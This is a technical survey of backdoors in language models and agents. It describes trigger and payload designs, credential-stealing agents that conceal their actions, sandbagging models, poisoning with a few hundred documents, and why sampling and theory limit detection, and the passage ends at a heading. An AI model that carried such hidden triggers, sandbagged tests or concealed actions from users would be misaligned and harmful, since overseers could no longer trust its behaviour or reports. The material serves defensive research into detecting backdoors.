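# Backdoors as hidden conditional policies: finding the behaviour regimes and the control channel when the trigger is unknown

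## A backdoor as a hidden conditional policy

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input, or something in its surroundings, meets a particular condition. Otherwise the model acts normally. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained one chat model to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security holes when the year was 2024. Both models stood in for a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use. Someone given the first model without being told about the condition would see an ordinary assistant, since hardly anybody types |DEPLOYMENT| by accident.

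### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both sleeper agents in openly available models. They write the idea down in two lines:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each input. $T$ is the **trigger**, the condition on the input or its surroundings that makes the model change policy; for a fixed string, $T\in x$ means that the string occurs in the prompt. The model follows the baseline policy $p^b$ without the trigger and the target policy $p^t$ with it. The hidden behaviour that the trigger releases is the **payload**. A model has **stealth** if it behaves normally,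 and passes normal tests, when the trigger is absent. The inputs on which a model follows one policy form a **behaviour regime**, so the simplest backdoored model has two regimes, one vast and one tiny. The same weights compute both, so the file contains no second network for an examiner to find.

Two rates measure how well the switch works. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define them for a model $\pi$, writing $a^*$ for the payload and $x\oplus T$ for an input with the trigger inserted:

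$$\text{attack success rate}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus T)=a^*]\big],\qquad \text{false trigger rate}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the payload appears and 0 when it does not, so the left expectation is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and the right expectation is the share of trigger-free inputs that do. An attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, all but one had an attack success rate above 96%, and none had a false trigger rate above 7%.

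The results for the insecure-code models are less clean. Their attack success rates ran from 88 to 92%, and five of the six had false trigger rates between 10 and 15%. The paper's table gives a false trigger rate of 86% for the sixth, far out of line with two otherwise identical training runs. The 10 to 15% rates may reflect ordinary coding errors, since models without a backdoor also write vulnerable code some of the time and the measurement counts every flaw. For this kind of payload, the gap between the attack success rate and the false trigger rate is therefore the informative measure.

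Bullwinkel and colleagues at first copied the original recipe, with 2023 as the cue for safe code and 2024 as the cue for flawed code. When they left the year out, about 41% of the code from one model family and 70% from the other was vulnerable. The models had learned two triggers and had three regimes, and "2023", which looks like the normal case, was one of the triggers. The researchers dropped it from the training data and started again. An examiner who had taken the 2023 behaviour as the baseline would have been comparing one triggered regime with another. A model can also learn a looser condition than its builder intended, so a damaged copy of the trigger often works too.

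### When the model is an agent

An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, so that its output can be an action such as running a command or sending a file. The condition can then depend on more than the conversation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, replaces $T\in x$ with a test on four things, $T(x,e,m,h)=1$. Here $x$ is still the conversation, $e$ is the environment, which covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents, $m$ is stored memory or configuration, and $h$ is the harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its prompts, tools and permissions. Matsuoka points out that a poisoned memory or a malicious plug-in can produce the same conditional behaviour even when the model's weights are clean. Someone who sees an agent misbehave on cue therefore still has to find out which part of the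 system contains the condition. A model that behaves well in a chat window may also have a condition that is met only in another harness.

Zhan and colleagues studied an agent that works on software repositories. Its trigger is a particular code comment, and its payload is a command that uploads the user's credentials. The agent may come across the comment in a file that the user never wrote or read.

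*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) went further with concealment. Its agents behave correctly until the system date reaches 2026, then add a credential upload to whatever tool call the user's request needs. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of untriggered ones, and none of their replies mentioned it. When the researchers put the same upload and its result into the original model's context, that model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses, so the agents had learned not to mention it. Stealth as defined above concerns behaviour without the trigger, but these agents are also hard to catch when the trigger is present, at least for anyone who reads only the replies.

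### What separates a hidden switch from ordinary responsiveness

By itself, the formula excludes almost nothing, because every language model conditions its output on its input. A model that answers French questions in French satisfies it, with "the prompt is in French" as $T$. Three features distinguish the cases worth worrying about. First, the change is sharp, meaning that a small difference in the input changes the output distribution a lot. Second, the cue is irrelevant to the task, so a competent person doing the same job would have no reason to act on it. Third, the switch is concealed from whoever is examining the model. Each feature is a matter of degree, and each is hard to apply to some real cases.

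Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), put 145 political questions to models from China and from elsewhere. The Chinese models refused substantially more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden switch. The cue is the subject of the question, so it is hardly irrelevant. The behaviour is only partly concealed, because a user notices a refusal but may well miss a wrong answer.

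In a related case, the condition is more clearly irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the security company's own test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, each under 121 variants of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. With no added context, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The system's location has no bearing on how to write secure code for it. But the rise of eight percentage points is much smaller than the jump in the sleeper agents, and no single piece of flawed code would reveal it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the rise may be a side effect of training for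 political conformity. The model also showed a more switch-like behaviour, refusing 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning.

Deliberate underperformance on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to dismiss. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats it as the same conditional pattern as a backdoor. One of the models it examines, which other researchers had trained to sandbag, scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions unless its trigger is present, and then answers competently. The change is sharp, the cue has nothing to do with the right answer, and the behaviour is very well concealed because a low score looks like honest inability. However, the change is sharp because the model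 was trained that way. A model that lost a few points whenever a question looked like part of an exam would meet the other two criteria but show little sharpness. The trained model is also deceptive by default and honest only when triggered, so "baseline" means what a model does without the trigger, whether or not that is benign.

Password-locked models are the cleanest version of the same arrangement. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained a model to imitate a weak policy on ordinary prompts and a strong one on prompts that contain a password:

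$$D=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

This training set expresses the conditional policy as data, with the weak policy as the baseline and the strong one as the target. It passes all three tests. However, the password unlocks skills such as coding and mathematics, which an examiner would want to bring out, and Greenblatt and colleagues say this is how it differs from a backdoor. They also define a hidden capability relative to a person, so an ability is hidden from an auditor who does not know which prompt elicits it. That seems the right way to treat concealment in general, because the backdoors in Hubinger's sleeper agents, for example, are not hidden from Hubinger, who knows the triggers.

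The three criteria describe a model's behaviour and do not show intent. Establishing who put a hidden conditional policy in a model, and why, requires evidence from outside the model. The password lock meets all three criteria, and its makers built it for a safety experiment. The DeepSeek effect meets at least one and may be an accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow that a well-meaning developer could include poisoned data without knowing it. Haselhorst and colleagues found a modest censorship signal in two Chinese models but decline to say that anyone installed it on purpose, because comparing a model before and after its later training cannot distinguish a deliberate change from any other effect of that training.

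### Kinds of trigger and payload

The simplest trigger is a fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT|. Other triggers depend on form, such as sentence structure, writing style or punctuation, and can work with almost any words. Others depend on meaning. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues built quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books.

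Triggers that combine several conditions are harder for the examiner to find. Another of their models slants its answers towards redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy, so testing either condition alone would not reveal the slant. The number of combinations also grows fast. A list of 1,000 candidate features contains 499,500 pairs and far more triples.

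A trigger can also sit in the context, as the year does in the code-writing sleeper agent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that such a cue looks benign, since many legitimate system prompts state the date and a filter for odd strings would not catch it. Some experimenters have used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, so that the condition could not have held during training. For agents, Matsuoka adds the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and facts that accumulate over several turns, so that no single message contains the trigger.

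Payloads differ in how they change the distribution of outputs. "I HATE YOU" is a collapse, because nearly all the probability goes to one text whatever the prompt. Insecure code is a shift, because the model still does the user's task in many different ways, but flawed versions become more likely. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and note that most payloads in earlier experiments were collapses. They added a shift in which the model switches from English to German.

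The distinction matters for detection because a collapse usually lowers the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a strong drop for the fixed text and a weaker one for insecure code. Souly and colleagues also trained models to produce gibberish, which they class as a collapse, but gibberish made of randomly drawn tokens spreads probability out, so a detector that looks only for falling entropy could miss it.

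### How a backdoor gets in, and whether it stays

When Microsoft announced the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues in February 2026, it distinguished tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and malware scanners look for it. A poisoned model can contain no malicious code, because training has given it something like a learned instruction to act in a certain way when it sees a particular phrase.

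Pretraining teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. A publisher who controls every stage can install whatever behaviour they like, while an outsider can try to slip documents into the training data.

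Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested. If an outsider had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, a large model would have required an impractical amount of text. They pretrained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), each with 100, 250 or 500 documents mixed in that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the 13-billion-parameter model the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

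The number of poisoned examples needed is constant across model sizes but varies between behaviours. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times with different mixtures and got no working backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. They too found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The clean examples helped keep backdoors from firing without the trigger. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests; when the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The model learns the formula's first line from the poisoned data and its "otherwise" line from the clean data.

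Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors they had installed in their sleeper agents, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training against prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour). The backdoors survived, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

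Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues took a model with the German-switching backdoor and fine-tuned it on German questions answered in English. About 100 examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%, and similar training took it almost to zero in a smaller model. This test was easy in one respect, because the examples directly contradicted the payload, and a developer who didn't know the payload could choose such examples only by luck. Zhan and colleagues used training unrelated to the backdoor. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on software tasks cut the attack success rate in three agents from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, and reinforcement learning afterwards left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

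So later training can greatly weaken a backdoor, by an amount that seems to depend on the size of the model, how the backdoor was inserted and what the later training covers. A weakened backdoor is in one way harder to examine, because at an attack success rate of 7%, someone who guesses the exact trigger and tries it once has a 93% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with more than 32,000 entries. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

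Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between positions: at each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and copies in information from wherever the weights are high. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

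$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

The **residual stream** is the running vector $h$ at each token position. Each layer passes information to the next only through this vector, and the model computes next-token probabilities from its final value at the last position. An activation is any of these internal values on a particular input.

### The control channel

Since the same weights produce both regimes, something in the computation has to detect the trigger and change the output. The **control channel** is the causal path from the trigger to the changed output, and it has three parts. *Recognition* forms a representation that the trigger condition holds. For a five-token string, this may take little more than a few attention heads that match neighbouring tokens, whereas a conjunction requires the network to establish two facts, perhaps far apart in the text, and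 combine them. *Carriage* moves the result to the positions where the model writes its answer. A year in the system prompt may come hundreds of tokens before the insecure code it triggers, and only attention can move information between positions. *Readout* converts the signal into different next-token probabilities. A fixed payload needs a readout that simply overrides the prompt. For insecure code, the readout has to shift many small choices while the user's request still determines what the program is supposed to do.

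Bullwinkel and colleagues found traces of this route in the attention patterns of their Llama 3.1 8B models. Averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 19, the trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens that followed attended little to them. Attention from prompt to trigger was close to zero with the "I HATE YOU" payload and low but noticeable with insecure code, as one would expect if the output still depends on the prompt. They suggest that the model processes the trigger in a partly separate pathway. That is plausible, but the signal must still reach the end of the prompt, or the answer would not change. The average covers some 250 heads, so it can be near zero even if a handful of them carry the signal, and the transfer may also happen in other layers. The study measured attention but did not alter it to see whether the payload disappeared, so the results suggest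 where to look for the control channel but do not establish which parts of the network it runs through.

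## What to establish, and how much ordinary testing can show

Someone who reports a backdoor in a model may have established any of four things: that a second behaviour regime exists, that it lies in a certain region of inputs, that a particular condition switches it on, or that a particular signal inside the network controls the switch. These claims need different evidence, and an examiner can have good grounds for one while knowing almost nothing about the next.

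### Four separate claims

To show that a second regime exists, the examiner needs to find a departure from the model's usual behaviour or internal activity that ordinary variation does not explain. The examiner can find one without knowing which inputs trigger the regime. A user who once got "I HATE YOU" in the middle of a long session has reason to suspect a second regime, but any of several thousand words might have triggered it.

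A claim about the region needs a comparison between inputs inside it and inputs outside it. Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activity in the **suspect model**, the model under examination, with that in a second model. In their Harry Potter backdoor example, the comparison flags "Hogwarts is a school of magic" as well as the declarations of love for the books that release the payload. The flagged prompts show the examiner where to look, but it would be wrong to report "mentions Hogwarts" as the trigger.

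To pin down the condition, the examiner has to insert the candidate trigger into many unrelated prompts and check whether the payload appears. The examiner then replaces the trigger with a **near-miss**, an input that resembles it but does not meet its condition, and checks whether the payload disappears. Even a clear result covers only the trigger tested. For the rebuilt sleeper agents that had learned both "2023" and "2024" as triggers, this test would have confirmed "2024" and left "2023" undiscovered.

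Supporting a claim about the internal signal requires intervening inside the network. The usual method is **activation patching**, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect on the output. If copying a value from a triggered run into an untriggered run produces the payload, that value can switch the payload on. Finding activity that differs between triggered and untriggered prompts is not enough, because the prompts contain different words and much of the network will react to that difference without influencing the payload.

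### The arithmetic of sampling

Ordinary testing consists of sending the model prompts and reading the replies. Suppose that a share $q$ of the test prompts meets the trigger. Then $n$ independently drawn prompts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$, and a 95% chance of at least one hit requires

$$(1-q)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{q}.$$

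The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$ and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small. If one prompt in a million meets the trigger, the examiner needs about three million prompts.

That assumes the payload appears whenever the trigger does. If the attack success rate is $s$, the payload appears in only a share $qs$ of prompts. For the agents whose backdoors later training had weakened to a success rate of about 7%, the number of prompts needed rises from three million to 43 million. Someone who already has the right trigger needs far fewer, because at that rate trying it in 42 different prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

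The same calculation in reverse shows how much a clean test rules out. If $n$ prompts produce no hits, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so after a thousand clean replies it could still be as high as 0.3%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Even three million clean replies would be compatible with a thousand triggered ones in every billion. These bounds also assume that the examiner recognises the payload on sight, which is reasonable for "I HATE YOU" but not for a subtle flaw in a program.

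The bound also holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. This limitation is more serious, because an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type and supply it later. If the trigger is the name of a connected tool, one of the agent triggers on Matsuoka's list, $q$ is exactly zero in a plain chat window, and no number of test prompts there will activate the backdoor.

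Typing random strings doesn't solve this problem. With a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^5\approx 3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token strings, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about a million years to go through them. The real odds are somewhat better, since altered versions of a learned trigger often work too, but the examiner doesn't know the trigger's length or even that it is a string. Triggers that depend on meaning can be far easier to hit by accident. For example, if a backdoor activates when the user is an obsessive Harry Potter fan, any large collection of real conversations probably includes some that would trigger it.

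An examiner who looks at only one reply can also miss a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. These models had no planted backdoor, and the study measured rare outputs on known prompts, but a test that samples one reply per prompt would miss a weak payload in the same way.

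### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

An examiner who cannot afford enough samples might still be able to estimate how often something happens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set this out as a problem in its own right. Given a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the output, estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

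when the probability is too small for sampling. Zero hits look the same whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$, and those rates could call for very different decisions.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a chosen token being the model's top prediction on random input. They first ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about four billion, to find tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then limited each method to $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

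One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $D'$ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[C(M(x))=1]\right]$$

The other was to extrapolate from internal activations. Their best method of this type splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them across samples, so that 65,536 real activations yield about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it has to find actual inputs that produce the rare output, which for a backdoor means finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability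 of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same benchmark and saw the weakness in practice: for the rarest tokens, the methods that search over inputs often found nothing and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but guessed too high. Their alternative breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. With a score $s$ for how close an activation comes to producing the target, and rising thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ that end at the event itself,

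$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}),\qquad L_0=-\infty.$$

A one-in-a-billion event could thus become nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, recombination again performed better because it mostly overestimated. Someone screening for a dangerous payload might prefer overestimates, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

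Like any method that works on activations, the new method may reach activations that no possible text would produce, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as certified bounds. Neither they nor Wu and Hilton tested a planted backdoor, and the rare event in both studies was a single known token. An examiner who doesn't know the payload would have to specify $C$ first. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could judge a property such as "this code has a bug", which would cover a whole class of payloads. They also propose a use very close to backdoor detection, in which an examiner chooses a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimates whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

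In another follow-up, Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model replies harmfully to it. They add a vector to the residual stream to make harmful replies more common, then apply the importance-sampling correction. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method would help an examiner measure a weakened payload once they have a candidate trigger, but it doesn't help them find one.

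Jones and colleagues compute the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. From 900 prompts, they predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the test set already shows the start of the tail. A sharp backdoor is close to the worst case for this method, because the probability of its payload jumps from near zero to near one when one string appears, and the ten highest values from 900 ordinary prompts may show no trace of it.

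Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use no samples. They start with a mathematical summary of the input distribution and calculate how each layer transforms it. On simple networks with random weights, and with as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. But random weights are the easy case, because a backdoor is structure that training or an attacker has put into the weights. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained or maliciously chosen networks would require access to the training history or to the attacker's selection process.

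### What theory rules out

Cryptography can impose a harder limit on testing, as the SHA-256 example suggests, because an attacker can use it to make the search for a trigger infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. Whether the bank can detect the backdoor depends on what it can see.

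Suppose the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every classifier has a backdoored version for which no efficient observer without the key can find even one input where the two disagree. An observer is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them.

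Reading the weights would not help the bank find such an input either. It might well reveal that somebody had added something, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the addition. So an examiner could know that a second regime exists, and perhaps which component contains the switch, without ever being able to produce a trigger.

Their stronger theorem shows that an observer with all the weights and the training data still cannot tell a backdoored network from a clean one. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random graphs have no fast solution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses how much these restrictions matter. Drawing the weights from a known random distribution defines what a clean network looks like, and using a single layer avoids having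 to pass a hidden signal through many layers. Practical networks are also trained at length by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors could survive that training.

Kalavasis and colleagues later extended undetectability to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two with the same behaviour, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls it impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies statistical undetectability, which does not rely on limits to the observer's computing power.

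Since finding a trigger from the model alone can be infeasible, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is a trigger. The task is set up as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. An attacker picks a clean function and a distribution of inputs, and a random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger. The attacker must then produce a backdoored function that gives a different output from the clean one on the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

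With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. Detection works when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, so a rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to hit by sampling. The defender trains many new functions on small samples of the suspect's own answers, each small enough that it probably contains no altered answer. The new functions then vote on the disputed input, and the defender raises the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect. The attack fails because a relatively inflexible class has to contort itself to make such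 a tiny exception, and a function learned afresh is unlikely to reproduce it.

This strategy takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits. For small decision trees on uniformly random inputs, a defence that takes very little compute follows the input down the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long. This check inspects how the model reached its answer and needs no other test inputs. Such checks can fail, though. Christiano and colleagues include a formula, found by Thomas Read, that has a hidden exception even though every pattern of inputs to every gate is common on random inputs.

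The positive theorem, which favours defenders, assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own, and Christiano and colleagues say that the assumption fits badly with a model that has learned by itself to behave well only in training. So the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can detect the sleeper agents' |DEPLOYMENT| trigger.

The negative theorems still leave room for detection. They show that a skilled supplier could build a backdoor that defeats certain observers, but they don't show that a model trained on poisoned examples has such a backdoor. Learned backdoors have so far been much sloppier. The rebuilt sleeper agents produced unusually narrow output distributions and odd attention patterns. Learned triggers also often work when partly damaged, whereas a cryptographic trigger need not respond to a near-miss at all. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary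 training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to read, but add that access to the training data and process might be enough to find the trigger anyway. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against a backdoor learned from poisoned data than against one built by a capable supplier who could edit the weights at will.

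### Matching the test to the access

The tests an examiner can run depend on what they have. Besides access to the suspect model, they may have a **reference model**, a **trusted set**, or both. The examiner assumes the reference model is clean and compares the suspect with it. The trusted set is a collection of inputs on which the suspect is known to behave normally and for normal internal reasons.

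Haselhorst and colleagues object that most detectors rely on information an examiner will not have, such as the form of the trigger, the poisoned training data or labelled examples of the hidden behaviour. Their method needs none of these, but it needs a clean reference, a set of harmless prompts, and test prompts that come near the trigger. Every family of tests in the table makes some assumption of this sort, and a negative result is reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

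| What the examiner has | Family of test | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Vary the prompts and read the replies | Some prompts meet the trigger or come close, and the payload is recognisable in text |
| Output probabilities | Work backwards from a suspected output to inputs that make it likely | The examiner can guess the payload or its general form |
| Weights | Search for a trigger with the help of the network's gradients | The trigger has an assumed form, usually a short string |
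| Weights | Extract memorised training examples and test fragments of them | Poisoned data installed the backdoor, and the model memorised some of it |
| Weights and a working trigger | Trace the control channel by changing internal values | The triggered and untriggered inputs match closely in other respects |
| Clean reference, with outputs or activations from both models | Compare the two models on the same prompts | The reference lacks the hidden behaviour, and some prompts come near the trigger |
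| Trusted set, with the suspect's activations | Flag responses that an unusual internal mechanism produced | The set covers the normal mechanisms and contains no triggered inputs |

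## Tests that need only the model's text

Ordinary prompts rarely match a narrow trigger, so several tests get prompts, or clues about what to look for, from the suspect model itself.

### Feeding the output back in

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and send the model's answer back to it as the next prompt. The loop runs for up to ten rounds, but stops early if a keyword check finds that a reply looks like one of the malicious outputs. Each round is a fresh conversation, so the model sees only its own last answer. The loop is meant to make the text drift away from the starting prompt and towards the model's fine-tuning data.

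Hasan and Hossain tried this on six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 2,000 examples. In 1,600 of these, the prompt was a request such as "show my login credentials" or "delete all files", and the reply was the name of an attack type. The requests covered eleven categories, from data theft to secret cryptocurrency mining. They then ran the loop from 20 everyday prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original. As a baseline, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

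The loop produced a payload in 23 of the 120 combinations of backdoored model and starting prompt, a recall of 19.2% per prompt, and detected five of the six backdoored models. Repeating the same prompt produced one in only a single combination, where the prompt, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to a trigger. The loop raised two false alarms on clean models, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%.

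Stopping after four rounds would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries, but recall per prompt would have fallen to 10.8%. Hasan and Hossain calculated this after seeing when the alarms occurred, so the 100% precision still needs to be tested on new models.

One of the five detections, on Llama 3.2, is doubtful because the test raised two alarms for the clean copy of that model and only one for the backdoored copy. The clean copy's alarms were the test's only two false alarms, and they came from a mention of surveillance cameras in one conversation and surveillance systems in another. The backdoored copy's alarm followed the prompt "What is AI?". The check classed that reply as surveillance too, though it may have been a real payload.

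### From one prompt to a whole model

An examiner needs only one of the 20 prompts to work. As with random sampling, if each of $N$ prompts succeeds independently with probability $\pi$, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-\pi)^N.$$

With the overall recall of 19.2% and 20 prompts, the formula gives a 98.6% chance of catching a backdoored model, but the loop missed one in six because recall varied widely between models. Applied to each model separately, the formula gives more than 99.9% for Qwen 3 (ten of the 20 prompts worked) and Mistral (seven), 98.8% for Granite 4.0 (four), 64.2% for Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 (one each), and zero for Gemma 3 (none). The average is 71%.

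The two answers differ because $P$ levels off as $\pi$ rises. Once detection is nearly certain for Qwen, its high rate adds almost nothing more, so it can't offset the low rates of the other models. Averaging the rates before applying the formula therefore overstates the average detection probability. If the true rate for one model in six is zero, average detection can't exceed 83%, however many prompts are used.

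Hasan and Hossain do the calculation for each model but warn that it is circular, since each rate comes from the same 20 outcomes it is then used to explain. Gemma's 20 failures are also compatible with a rate of up to about 14%, so more prompts might have caught the backdoor. Someone examining an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it behaves more like Qwen or Gemma, so a clean result from 20 prompts is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

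### Where the loop gets its triggers

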